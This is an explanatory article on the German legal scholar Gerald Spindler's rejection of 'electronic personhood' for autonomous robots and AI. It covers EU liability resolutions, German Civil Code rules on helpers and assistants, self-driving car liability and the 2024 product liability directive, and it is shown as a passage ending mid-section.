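# Gerald Spindler on Electronic Personhood and Legal Subjectivity for Autonomous AI Systems

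## The European Parliament's "electronic person" and the problem it was meant to solve

Gerald Spindler (1960–2023) was a German scholar of private and economic law. He joined the University of Göttingen in 1997 and held its chair for civil, commercial and comparative law and for the law of multimedia and telecommunications, according to the university's *Chair Holder* page. He advised German and European lawmakers on internet law and sat on an EU expert group on new technologies from 2018 or 2019. He died on 11 September 2023, as the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law announced in *In remembrance of Gerald Spindler* (2023).

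Part of Spindler's work dealt with who pays when an autonomous system injures someone. An autonomous system is a machine or program whose behaviour its programmers have not fully fixed and cannot fully predict. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" and owe the compensation themselves. Spindler rejected this idea.

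### Legal capacity

Only someone with legal capacity, the ability to hold legal rights and duties, can owe compensation. Humans have it from birth. Legislators also gave it to companies because they found it useful for a company to be able to own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. If a baking company's oven sets fire to the house next door, the neighbour can sue the company, which pays out of its own money. The neighbour can't sue the oven, because it has no legal capacity and so can't own property or owe compensation.

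Robots currently have the same legal status as an oven. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg social democrat who drafted the Parliament's text, wanted members to ask whether that should change. In *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) asked whether robots should count as natural persons (humans), legal persons (such as companies), animals or objects, or whether they needed a new category. A company has legal capacity without having a mind, so one could take the question seriously without believing that robots think. Delvaux described a robot's autonomy as "purely technological", and the phrase remained in the final text.

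Legislators can also grant partial legal capacity, which gives an entity only the rights or duties that a particular function requires. An electronic person would probably have this kind of capacity, since its function would be to pay victims. Someone would still have to fund it, because a robot that owes €50,000 and owns nothing cannot compensate the person it injured.

### How a victim can end up with no one to sue

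Suppose a café owner uses a small delivery robot that learns from experience how to get through crowds. She is its operator, the person who decides to use it and benefits from its use. She follows the manual, installs every update and sends the robot out only in daylight. After some months, the robot learns to save time by passing close behind people who have just stopped walking. One of them steps back, falls over it and breaks his wrist.

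He may first consider suing the café owner. That claim would normally rest on fault liability, which arises only if someone acted intentionally or carelessly. She did neither, so the claim fails. A fault claim against the manufacturer also fails if its engineers tested the robot properly and could not have foreseen what it would learn. According to the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), existing rules similarly apply only if the robot's behaviour can be traced to a specific human who could have foreseen and avoided it.

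Product liability looks more promising, because it makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. The European directive that applied in 2017, which dated from 1985, required the injured man to prove his damage, a defect in the robot and a causal link between them. He can easily prove the injury to his wrist, but proving a defect is harder because the robot left the factory working as its designers intended. Parliament wrote that the directive covered only "manufacturing defects", which was too narrow a reading. Under Article 6, a product was defective if it lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect, and a robot that can teach itself to brush past pedestrians may well lack that safety.

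But even then, the manufacturer had defences. Under Article 7, it could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen only after the product went on sale, an attractive argument when the robot learned the behaviour on the street. In most member states, it could also plead development risk, meaning that nobody could have discovered the danger given the state of knowledge when the product came onto the market. If either defence succeeds, only the robot is left to hold liable, and it has no legal capacity. The man then bears the cost of his wrist injury himself, a result lawyers call a liability gap.

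I have built the example so that nobody is to blame, and real cases will often be murkier.

Someone may well have been careless, but the victim cannot prove it. The European Parliament's 2020 resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* emphasizes this version of the problem. Tracing an accident to a particular piece of code, input or data can be extremely expensive or impossible. An operator may argue that the system acted autonomously and was therefore outside her control. A bystander often does not know that an AI system is operating nearby, and has no contract with its operator on which to base a claim.

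Strict liability also closes the gap in some cases. Many countries impose it for harm from permitted but risky activities, such as driving cars or keeping dangerous animals, whether or not anyone was careless. If a self-driving car had broken the man's wrist in a country with such a rule for cars, he could have claimed from someone, however unforeseeable the car's behaviour. In 2017 Parliament acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for a robot, but two recitals later it declared that traditional rules "will not suffice" once robots take autonomous decisions. The second statement is true only of machines that no strict liability rule covers.

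### What the Parliament asked for in 2017

Parliament adopted the resolution, procedure number 2015/2103(INL), on 16 February 2017. DW reported the vote as 396 to 123, but the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017) procedure file gives 451 to 138. In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to consider six options when assessing the impact of a future law.

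Five of the six are about money and paperwork:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, taken out by producers or owners, as with cars;
- (b) a compensation fund, including for damage that no insurance covers;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, with a single fee or regular contributions;
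- (e) a registration number linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and how far the fund was liable for damage to property.

The electronic person comes last, as option (f). Parliament asked the Commission to study whether robots should "in the long run" receive a legal status of their own. Under that status, "at least the most sophisticated" autonomous robots could count as electronic persons and would have to pay for the damage they cause. The status would "possibly" apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. "In the long run" defers the idea, and "at least" leaves room to include simpler robots later. The mention of third parties extends the proposal beyond accidents to contracts, because Parliament was also worried about machines that choose their counterparts, negotiate terms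 and conclude agreements.

Parliament's proposal covered only robots, and its definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so a trading program or a chatbot with no body would not have qualified. Members did not mention any rights for the electronic person.

Parliament also left the Commission a more immediate choice, between strict liability and what it called a risk management approach. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. Under risk management, one looks for the person "who was able to minimise the risks" (Mańko, 2017, *New laws needed for robots*, written for the Parliament's research service) and deal with their consequences. Members presented these as alternatives, but strict liability concerns what a victim has to prove, while risk management concerns whom to pursue. A legislator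 could easily combine them by making the person best able to control the risk strictly liable.

The resolution was not binding law. Under Article 225 of the EU treaty, Parliament may ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Parliament requested a directive that followed the recommendations in the resolution's annex. In the annex, members said that an insurance scheme and a supplementary fund "should be established", and they called for a register of advanced robots. The annex does not mention the electronic person, so the Commission could have granted every item in it without making any robot a person. The Commission's reply of 16 May 2017, as the National Law Review described it, announced work on product liability and product safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding.

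### How the wording softened

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, and the group met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016. The draft Delvaux presented on 31 May 2016 was bolder than the final text. It proposed electronic personhood without the qualifiers "in the long run" and "possibly", and gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to pay for damage. Delvaux also wanted strict liability as the rule, while the final text left the choice open.

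Her version of the compensation fund suggests how an electronic person might have acquired money. Besides paying victims, the fund was to allow financial operations "in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. Members later deleted this rather hastily. Option (b) in the adopted text still states that the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, but there is no mention of what else it would do.

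Parliament also made a less noticed but deeper change to Delvaux's text. She had written that the greater a robot's autonomy, the lower the responsibility of other parties should be, although its "teacher" should bear more the longer its "education" lasted. On that view, the humans' share can shrink as the robot becomes more autonomous, and the victim loses part of the claim unless the robot can owe the rest, as an electronic person could. In paragraph 56 of the adopted text, members wrote instead that greater autonomy means greater responsibility for the robot's trainer, and added that for the present responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". If the humans' share grows with autonomy, the robot seems to have nothing left to pay.

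The softer wording of option (f) came from a compromise amendment that the committee adopted on 12 January 2017, according to *European Parliament*, an article on the bioethics news site Genethique. The committee's version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, still had a seventh option, which would have let consumers claim collectively from manufacturers of malfunctioning machines. The full Parliament adopted a text without that option.

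Delvaux opened the debate on the eve of the vote by saying that robots are not human and that nobody intended to treat them as human, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, objected to both electronic personality and strict liability. She argued that people could not be active and empowered users of robots if all responsibility passed to the robots or their manufacturers. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, pointed to the EU safety legislation that already applied to robots and said that the Commission was reviewing the product liability directive. Supporters of electronic personality were concerned about victims, and one member described the status in the European Parliament's (2017) explanations of vote as a way to ease compensation "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed".

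### The Parliament's change of position in 2020

In 2018 a group of experts protested against electronic personality in an open letter, and by 2020 Europe had elected a new Parliament. On 20 October 2020 its members passed a resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. The resolution was again a request to the Commission, but this time members attached the full text of a proposed regulation. They wrote that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems" and that any change in the law should start by making clear that such systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

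On the same day, they rejected legal personality for AI in a second resolution, on intellectual property, for a different reason. According to the summary of the European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), they feared legal personality would discourage human creators.

The liability resolution gave as its reason that harm from an AI system is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with it. In the same paragraph, Members conceded that tracing a harmful act to a specific human input or design decision might be impossible in practice. Their solution was to make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable, so that the victim need not reconstruct the decision that went wrong. Operators of high-risk systems on an official list would be strictly liable and would have to carry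 insurance. For all other systems, the European Parliament kept fault liability but reversed the burden of proof, so that operators would be presumed at fault unless they showed that they had taken proper care.

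## Why Spindler rejected legal personality for machines

Spindler rejected the electronic person in 2016, before the Parliament voted on it. In *Digitale Wirtschaft*, Spindler (2016) asked whether the German Civil Code needed an update for the digital economy. Civil lawyers considered the same question at that year's Deutscher Juristentag, a congress of German lawyers that votes on proposals for law reform. Faust (2016) wrote the congress's expert opinion under the same title as Spindler's article, which opened a journal's series of essays accompanying the congress, *Begleitaufsätze zum 71. Deutschen Juristentag*. Katzenmeier, in *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens*, a survey of medical liability for AI, cites the last of the article's twelve pages, page 816, for the rejection of the electronic person.

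The congress met in September 2016, five months before the resolution, so the article can't be a reply to it. Spindler may have known the draft Delvaux presented in May, but the idea of legal personality for machines was older. Katzenmeier traces it to a 2008 book by Andreas Matthias on automata as bearers of rights and to a 2009 article by Susanne Beck.

### His other writings on robots

Spindler had already written about robots in 2014, in the essay "Zivilrechtliche Fragen beim Einsatz von Robotern" (civil law questions in the use of robots). It appeared in Hilgendorf's *Robotik im Kontext von Recht und Moral*, a collection on whether existing legal and moral concepts fit dealings between humans and machines or whether lawyers need new ones.

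His slides for a lecture on self-driving cars, given at Würzburg in November 2015, suggest that he expected the existing defendants to be enough. In *Selbststeuernde Fahrzeuge* (2016), he listed the keeper (the person who runs the car), the driver, the insurer, the car manufacturer, the software manufacturer and the network operator, but not the car itself. He wrote that the car's software could learn and adapt to new surroundings but could not fundamentally reprogram itself. He did not base an argument about legal personality on this, and such an argument would have been weak because a description of car software in 2015 can go out of date.

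After the Parliament's vote, he returned to the subject at a colloquium in Münster in April 2018. His paper became the chapter *User Liability and Strict Liability in the Internet of Things* (2019), and the organisers placed it in a session on the basis for liability and its "addressees", meaning the people who should owe compensation. In their introduction to the volume, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) recall the stir the resolution had caused. They refer readers to Spindler's chapter for several topics, including software as a product, the opacity of self-learning systems, insurance and strict liability for operators, but not for legal personality.

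Given its date and subject, this chapter is the most likely of Spindler's later texts to contain a direct answer to the Parliament. But Katzenmeier, writing years after the resolution, still cites the 2016 article for Spindler's rejection. The documented objection is therefore to the general idea of an electronic person rather than to the wording of option (f).

Spindler published two more essays in 2020. *Haftung für autonome Systeme* (Spindler 2020) updated his account of liability in some thirty pages. It appeared in *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht* (2020), an anniversary volume for Würzburg's research centre on robots and law. The volume was edited by Kusche, Valerius and Susanne Beck, who had written about the electronic person in 2009. The other essay, on medicine and information technology, appeared in a volume in honour of the medical lawyer Dieter Hart. Katzenmeier,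 who edited that volume, relies heavily on the essay, and his use of it is the best guide to how Spindler fitted machines into German law.

### What his refusal rested on

Spindler rejected the electronic person even though he thought some victims needed better protection. Katzenmeier cites page 816 a second time, among writings that identify a liability gap, so Spindler seems to have acknowledged the gap on the same page where he declined to fill it with a new legal person. In his Würzburg lecture, he had also said that the law needed reform wherever strict liability did not apply, because victims there struggle to prove what caused their injury.

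His grounds for the 2016 rejection are harder to establish. Zech, in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, also lists page 816 among writings on whether digital systems can have legal personality. Neither Zech nor Katzenmeier reports Spindler's reasoning or attributes to Spindler the obvious objection that a robot has no money of its own.

Katzenmeier does attribute to Spindler the point, from the 2020 essay on medicine, that AI systems lack legal capacity. They therefore cannot hold rights or duties, and no legal rule can be addressed to them. In *Ist der Roboter haftbar?*, Wendehorst (2020) explains the underlying idea that legal rules are directed at people, and that even a rule for companies reaches the humans who act for them. Rules about machines bind whoever makes or operates the machine. If a regulation requires surgical robots to stop when the camera fails and one of them carries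 on cutting, the manufacturer may have broken the regulation, but the robot has not.

This is right as a description of German law, but it would be circular as an argument against the electronic person. The Parliament knew that robots had no legal capacity and wanted the Commission to study whether to give them some, as legislators had once done for companies. Hawighorst's dissertation, *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is devoted to possible grounds for granting the status, a question that existing law can't settle. Katzenmeier, however, cites Spindler's point only to work out how existing law treats machines, which is a legitimate use of it.

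Katzenmeier also cites the essay for the view that machines are autonomous only in a technical sense, which is much less than the personal autonomy of a human being. This would count against making robots persons because they resemble us. It is a weak objection to the Parliament's proposal, which never depended on robots having minds.

Contracts are a better test of whether the law can do without legal capacity for machines, and here refusing it causes very little difficulty. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, point out that in high-frequency trading an algorithm decides the timing, number and size of orders. The Civil Code has no category for a declaration by a machine, and they suggest that an electronic person could fill the gap. But a court could also treat each order as the declaration of the firm that runs the algorithm. The firm would then bear the losses,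 which it has the money to do. If the algorithm were the contracting party, the other side would first have to find out what the algorithm owned.

### Section 278: answering for a helper's fault

Refusing machines legal personality has a greater drawback when a machine takes over work that an employee used to do. Suppose a hospital surgeon carelessly tears a patient's bowel while stitching it. The patient has a contract with the hospital, and under section 278 of the Civil Code a debtor is responsible for the fault of the helpers it uses to perform its obligations. The hospital therefore owes compensation even if it chose and supervised the surgeon impeccably.

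A robot stitching alone could make the same tear. Katzenmeier reports that a robot carried out a keyhole operation without human help for the first time in 2022. Some German scholars, including Gunther Teubner, would apply section 278 by analogy to such a case, so that a hospital gains no legal advantage by replacing staff with machines.

Katzenmeier disagrees. He argues that a device without legal capacity is not a subject whose conduct the law could attribute to the hospital. More importantly, in his view, a machine cannot be at fault. German courts judge negligence by a largely objective standard, but some subjective element remains, and a machine can't satisfy it. The hospital is therefore liable in contract only for its own breaches, such as poor maintenance or untrained staff.

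Katzenmeier cites Spindler for the premise that machines lack legal capacity, but cites other authors for the conclusion that section 278 therefore cannot be applied to machines by analogy. Given that premise, Spindler would probably have rejected the analogy too, but the citation does not prove it.

Spindler did take a position on section 630h, another rule that might have helped the patient. It presumes that the hospital made an error if the harm came from a risk the hospital could fully control. According to Katzenmeier, Spindler held that the hospital must fully control what the robot does in the particular situation, not just the decision to use it. An autonomous robot does not allow that. On Spindler's reading, the robot's unpredictability therefore makes the patient's case hard to prove and also deprives her of the presumption. Oliver Brand, another German scholar, reads the section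 more generously.

### Section 831: answering for an assistant's unlawful act

Section 831 requires no contract, so the man whose wrist the café's delivery robot broke can also rely on it. It makes a principal who gives an assistant a task pay for harm that the assistant unlawfully causes to a third party while carrying it out, even if the assistant is not at fault. The principal is not liable if she proves that she took proper care, chiefly in choosing and supervising the assistant, or that the harm would have happened anyway.

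Katzenmeier cites Spindler and several others for the view that autonomous systems can count as machine assistants under this section. Katzenmeier argues that a machine can act unlawfully even though it can't be at fault. He also thinks a machine is more like a human assistant than an animal, because it chooses between options within a certain range while an animal acts on instinct.

For the injured man, this is a real but small improvement. He no longer has to prove that the café owner was careless, because she has to prove that she was careful. But she was careful and can probably prove it. Katzenmeier expects most users to be able to prove the same, since they can't influence what an autonomous system decides, and he would abolish the defence.

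At this point Katzenmeier adds "but see also" and a reference to Spindler, which suggests that Spindler thought the defence harder to establish. Katzenmeier does not give the reason, but it may be that a user's duties become considerably stricter when AI is unpredictable, a view for which he cites another passage of the same essay. A café owner with more duties has more to prove. For example, if courts required her to review the robot's routes every week, she could no longer establish the defence just by following the manual.

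### Whether the two positions fit together

Spindler thus held that AI systems lack legal capacity and, eleven pages later, that they can be assistants under section 831. These positions appear to conflict because section 831 requires an unlawful act, and it is hard to see how a machine could break a legal rule if no legal rule can be addressed to it. Tobias Voigt doubts that the section can apply to AI because AI is not a legal subject, as Katzenmeier notes. Others deny that a machine can act unlawfully at all.

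I think the conflict mostly disappears when we consider who has to pay. Legal capacity determines who can owe compensation, and under section 831 the café owner owes it, not the robot. A court needs to examine the robot's conduct only to decide whether she is liable, and it can ask whether it would have been unlawful for a waiter to do the same thing. It can answer that without assuming that the robot had any duties of its own.

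According to Katzenmeier, one model for section 831 was the Roman rule that made the head of a household answer for harm done by his slave, who, like a machine, had no legal capacity. The parallel is imperfect, because a slave was a human being who could understand a prohibition and disobey it. Still, Roman law made one person liable for the acts of another who could not himself be a debtor. The example also shows that the law grants or withholds legal capacity, which is one more reason not to treat its absence as a decisive objection to the electronic person.

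This solution also affects section 278, where the machine would likewise owe nothing and the hospital would pay. If a robot can be an assistant under section 831 without legal capacity, the lack of it can hardly prevent the robot from being a helper under section 278. The difference has to come from fault, which section 278 requires of the helper and section 831 does not require of the assistant. One can therefore consistently reject the analogy to section 278 and accept the one to section 831, but only on the ground of fault, which Katzenmeier himself considers the more important reason. Spindler's point about legal capacity establishes little more than that the robot is not the debtor.

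The Juristentag shared Spindler's combination of views in 2022, when it voted to treat autonomous systems as assistants under section 831 and voted against the electronic person. Zech prefers to regard such systems as tools, however complex and powerful they become, and he also sees no need to treat them as independent actors. For the victim, the choice between "tool" and "assistant" matters mainly because an assistant's unlawful act shifts the burden of proof to the principal. Neither label helps the man with the broken wrist if the café owner proves that she took proper care. An electronic person with money behind it would have paid him, so anyone who rejects that status and still wants him compensated has to find another debtor.

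## Whom Spindler would hold liable instead

Spindler thought German law already held a suitable party liable for car accidents, namely the keeper (*Halter*), who runs the car. In his Würzburg lecture on self-driving cars, he saw no reason in principle to release keepers from strict liability once their cars drive themselves. The driver, the carmaker and the software supplier may owe compensation too, but they have defences that the keeper lacks.

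### One accident and four defendants

Suppose a dentist lends her self-driving car to her brother. On a rainy evening, the car turns into a side street and hits a roofer on the crossing because its software misclassified his dark umbrella as a shadow. The roofer breaks his leg and loses €40,000 in earnings. The carmaker had bought the software from a supplier.

The dentist is liable as keeper under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act. The roofer has to prove his injury and that the operation of the car caused it, but not that the dentist was careless or the software defective. Her main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside such as a landslide. An error in the car's own software does not qualify. Her compulsory insurance pays the claim, which a court may reduce if the roofer crossed against a red light.

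Her brother is liable only if he was negligent, and he will probably blame the software. Spindler thought this defence could succeed if the driver had taken every reasonable precaution, such as checking the system, installing updates and watching how the car behaved on the road. It would be much weaker if the brother had noticed the car steering wrongly the week before. The driver also has to prove that the software was faulty, which helps the roofer if nobody can explain the accident.

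The duty to watch is a problem because, as Spindler pointed out, a driver who must be ready to take over at any second cannot really use a self-driving car. He suggested applying the principle that German courts use when several people divide a task, under which each may rely on the others until there is reason for doubt. Strictly speaking, the brother would be relying on the carmaker, since the car owes him no duties.

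The roofer has two possible claims against the carmaker. For the first, under the Product Liability Act, he must prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused his injury. Lawyers were then debating whether software on its own was a product, but Spindler considered the debate irrelevant here because the software was part of the car. The carmaker's likely defence is development risk, for which it would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the problem with umbrellas when it put the car on the market.

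The roofer can also sue the carmaker for negligence. Spindler wanted especially strict design duties for self-driving cars because the potential danger is so great, and extensive duties to instruct users. A carmaker is not liable in negligence for a danger that nobody could foresee, but Spindler set a high standard for what it should have known. The carmaker's duties also continue after the sale. If it hears in spring that its cars keep narrowly missing people with umbrellas and does nothing, the roofer has a far better case in autumn. Spindler warned that monitoring cars on the road might conflict with data protection. He left open whether a carmaker must keep supplying updates that its contract with the buyer doesn't require.

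The supplier can also be liable for negligence, and Spindler counted map companies as suppliers. But the roofer would first have to trace the accident to the supplier's software, and he has little reason to try when the dentist's insurer will pay him. A carmaker that has paid compensation has more reason to pursue the supplier to recover the money. It then has to prove that the software caused the accident, so Spindler proposed that the car keep log files. He also expected carmakers to audit their suppliers intensively.

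Katzenmeier reports that Spindler also doubts whether manufacturers alone control systems that many suppliers have shaped. This is a reason not to hold only the manufacturer liable, although Gerhard Wagner, another German scholar, would put most of the liability there. It isn't a strong reason for choosing the keeper, because a carmaker can at least select its suppliers and test their software, while the dentist can do neither.

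### Why he kept the keeper's strict liability

Spindler gave three reasons for continuing to hold car keepers strictly liable. First, cars have always been a dangerous technology that nobody fully controls, and German law imposed strict liability for that reason long before cars contained any software. Second, victims can hardly protect themselves. Third, the keeper decides to use the technology.

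Lack of control is a good reason for liability without fault, but neither it nor the roofer's inability to protect himself determines who should be liable. Only the dentist's decision, as keeper, to put the car on the road is a reason to hold her in particular liable, and that decision was limited because she had no influence on how the car would react to an umbrella. One could just as well cite the carmaker's decision to sell the car.

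The case for holding the keeper liable is stronger on practical grounds. The roofer can find her through the number plate, she carries insurance, and he can win without anyone examining the software. Her insurer can then argue with the carmaker about what went wrong, which it is much better equipped to do than the injured roofer.

Spindler accepted that critics had been right to say strict liability discouraged innovation in the early phases of industrialisation, but he thought the history of the car had since disproved their argument. Keepers were strictly liable, and people still bought cars in enormous numbers. This shows that a new technology can spread under strict liability, but we can't tell whether liability slowed it down, because we can't observe how quickly cars would have spread otherwise.

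He also pointed out that the law caps what the keeper owes. At the time, section 12 of the Road Traffic Act limited strict liability for deaths and injuries to €5 million per accident in ordinary cases, which made the risk easier to insure.

Spindler also thinks insurers influence how safe cars are. What they learn from thousands of accident claims allows them to put pressure on manufacturers. If one model keeps hitting people carrying umbrellas, its insurers will probably notice before any single keeper does. They can then raise the premium for that model or try to recover what they paid out from the manufacturer. Holding keepers liable may therefore still give manufacturers an incentive to improve the software, even though keepers can't change it themselves. How well this works depends on whether insurers can prove what caused the accidents, which requires the log files.

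### Machines without a keeper

Spindler concluded that the law dealt much better with self-driving cars than with other information technology, especially IT security. He called for reform of the law on machines that no strict liability rule covers.

When a surgical robot tears a patient's bowel, the cause may be a software error, a worn joint, a nurse who positioned the patient wrongly, or all three. The patient would struggle to prove the cause because she was under anaesthetic and has no access to the robot. Spindler therefore proposed reversing the burden of proof for such victims and having machines record what they do.

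The two remedies work well together. Once the burden of proof is reversed, the hospital loses if the cause remains unknown, so it has good reason to buy a robot that keeps records. If the records show that the hospital did everything correctly, it can use them to defend itself.

But then the patient gets nothing from the hospital. A reversed burden of proof helps the victim when someone was careless and she can't prove it, but if nobody was careless, the defendant can prove that, as the café owner with the delivery robot probably could. Only strict liability or some kind of fund would compensate the victim in that case.

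In the lecture, Spindler recommended a mix of supervision by public authorities, liability law and technical standards for technology that nobody can fully control, and referred to a study he had written in 2007 for the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. He did not propose strict liability for all such machines. Supervision and standards are meant to prevent accidents, and liability deals with those that happen anyway. Standards also make lawsuits easier, because a court can compare what the manufacturer did with what the standard required.

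The European Commission proposed part of this mix in its 2021 draft of the AI Act. Spindler, in his opening chapter of *Challenges of Law and Technology* (Spindler and Muriel Ciceri, 2023), describes the draft as classic product safety law, with technical standards, certification and risk management for high-risk systems. The draft did not require anyone to pay compensation, but Spindler expected it to affect German liability through section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which makes a person liable for breaking a law meant to protect others. If a manufacturer skipped the required risk management for its surgical robot, the patient might be able to base a claim on that breach.

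Spindler also noticed that the Commission's definition of AI left out unpredictability and the "black box" effect, and so covered ordinary deterministic software. This would be a serious flaw in a liability rule. He argues for strict liability because the technology cannot be fully controlled, and that reason does not apply to a program whose every step its developers have fixed.

### His verdict on the Commission's 2022 proposals

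In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability, one replacing the 1985 product liability rules and the other adapting fault liability to AI. Spindler judged them very differently in *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2023). He wrote that the product liability proposal "seems to be revolutionary" because it treated software as a product. The AI liability proposal mainly made causation easier to prove and otherwise relied on national law.

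The contrast makes sense in light of his lecture. There he could leave aside whether software was a product, since the software he was discussing came inside a car. A diagnostic program that a hospital downloads is not part of a physical product, so product liability applies only if the program itself counts as a product. Spindler already wanted easier proof of causation when he gave the lecture. But the AI liability proposal did not make anyone strictly liable, so a patient would still have needed a national rule under which the hospital was at fault.

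Spindler argued for "a stricter liability model", but his abstract does not describe it, and the phrase could mean at least two things. He may have wanted operators to be strictly liable, as keepers are. This would fit the reasons he gave in Würzburg, and the European Parliament had asked for such a rule for high-risk systems in 2020. He also wrote, in his volume with Muriel Ciceri, that the debate on liability focused on some form of strict liability. Or he may have wanted a stricter rule for manufacturers, such as one without the development risk defence. Strict liability for operators seems more likely, but this is an inference from his other writings.

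### Product liability from December 2026

The product liability proposal became law as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text applied to products marketed after 9 December and the old directive only to those marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the mistake.

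Germany needed its own act to implement the directive. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill dated 25 February, set out the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the act had passed that week. The new rules take effect on 9 December and expressly cover apps, cloud services and AI systems, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) on the Apple news site ifun.de.

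Software is now a product under Article 4 of the directive, whether or not it comes inside a machine. If the dentist's car had been sold under the new rules, the roofer could claim from the carmaker, and also from the software supplier if its component made the car defective. Article 12 would allow him to demand the full amount from either. The European Parliament and Council thus dealt with systems built by many suppliers without deciding which company controls them. The dentist would still be liable as keeper, because Article 2 preserves national claims that don't depend on a defect.

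The directive does not adopt Spindler's suggestion to reverse the burden of proof, so the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But several presumptions come close to a reversal. A court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, as a car arguably does when it drives into a visible pedestrian. The court also presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it must disclose. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

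Disclosure under Article 9 covers only relevant evidence that the company has. The directive does not require a machine to keep log files, so part of Spindler's remedy depends on other rules.

If the café's delivery robot was sold after 8 December 2026, the man whose wrist it broke is also better off. Under Article 7, a court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Article 11(2) also prevents the manufacturer from arguing that the defect arose only once the robot was on the street, if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, and the manufacturer evidently could supply them, since the café owner installed every update.

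Development risk remains a defence. It depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so the manufacturer can't rely on the ignorance of its own engineers. The relevant period also seems to continue for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which would oblige it to keep up with new research after the sale. The defence looks weak for the delivery robot, because engineers have long known that learning systems find shortcuts nobody wanted. Article 18 lets member states exclude the defence for particular categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

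If the defence succeeds, Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. Such a scheme resembles the compensation fund that the European Parliament suggested in 2017, and it does not require an electronic person. However, the scheme is optional, and victims have no right to it.

The directive does not make the café owner liable for merely using the robot, because it applies to "economic operators" such as manufacturers, importers and distributors. She would count as a manufacturer only if she substantially modified the robot outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it into service or supplied it to others.

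The AI liability proposal would have helped the injured man with a fault claim against her. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). But the Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American criticism of European AI regulation may have played a part, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

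According to Spindler, the proposal would mostly have made causation easier to prove. The man with the broken wrist can already prove causation, because he fell over the robot. But the café owner was careful, and the proposal would not have made a careful owner liable. His claim against her therefore still depends on German fault rules, including section 831 if courts treat the robot as her assistant.

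## Where other European scholars agreed and disagreed

An injured person may get nothing from a business owner who proves that she took proper care. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, expects such cases to become more common as people delegate more decisions to software, and he wants to give software agents partial legal capacity. Like Spindler, Marietta Auer, Gerhard Wagner and Christiane Wendehorst reject a new legal status, but they differ in their reasons and in their views on who should pay.

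### Whether software needs a legal status

Teubner would give software agents partial legal capacity only so that a court could treat an agent's decision as the conduct of a helper, for which the operator is liable as an employer is for staff. The operator would pay and the agent itself would owe nothing, unlike the electronic person that the European Parliament had in mind.

Teubner requires that the agent choose between alternatives by balancing several criteria. Its programmer must be unable to predict or explain its choices and able only to correct them afterwards. A thermostat would not qualify. Teubner does not require intelligence, feelings or consciousness.

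Suppose a credit agency lets such an agent decide which small firms to flag as likely to go bankrupt. The agent weighs payment records, news reports and court filings, and flags a healthy printing firm. Two suppliers stop delivering, and the printer loses an order worth €60,000. The agent worked as designed, and nobody at the agency was careless.

Most authors would close such gaps with strict liability, but Teubner thinks they misunderstand the risk. Strict liability covers dangerous objects, and courts apply it without asking whether anyone acted unlawfully. With an autonomous agent, the danger is that its decision may be wrong. Warning lenders about a firm is often lawful, so a court has to weigh the interests on both sides to decide whether this warning was unlawful. Strict liability rules also tend to exclude purely financial loss, the only kind the printer has suffered. Teubner would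 therefore make the operator liable whenever the agent's decision was unlawful, no matter how careful the operator had been.

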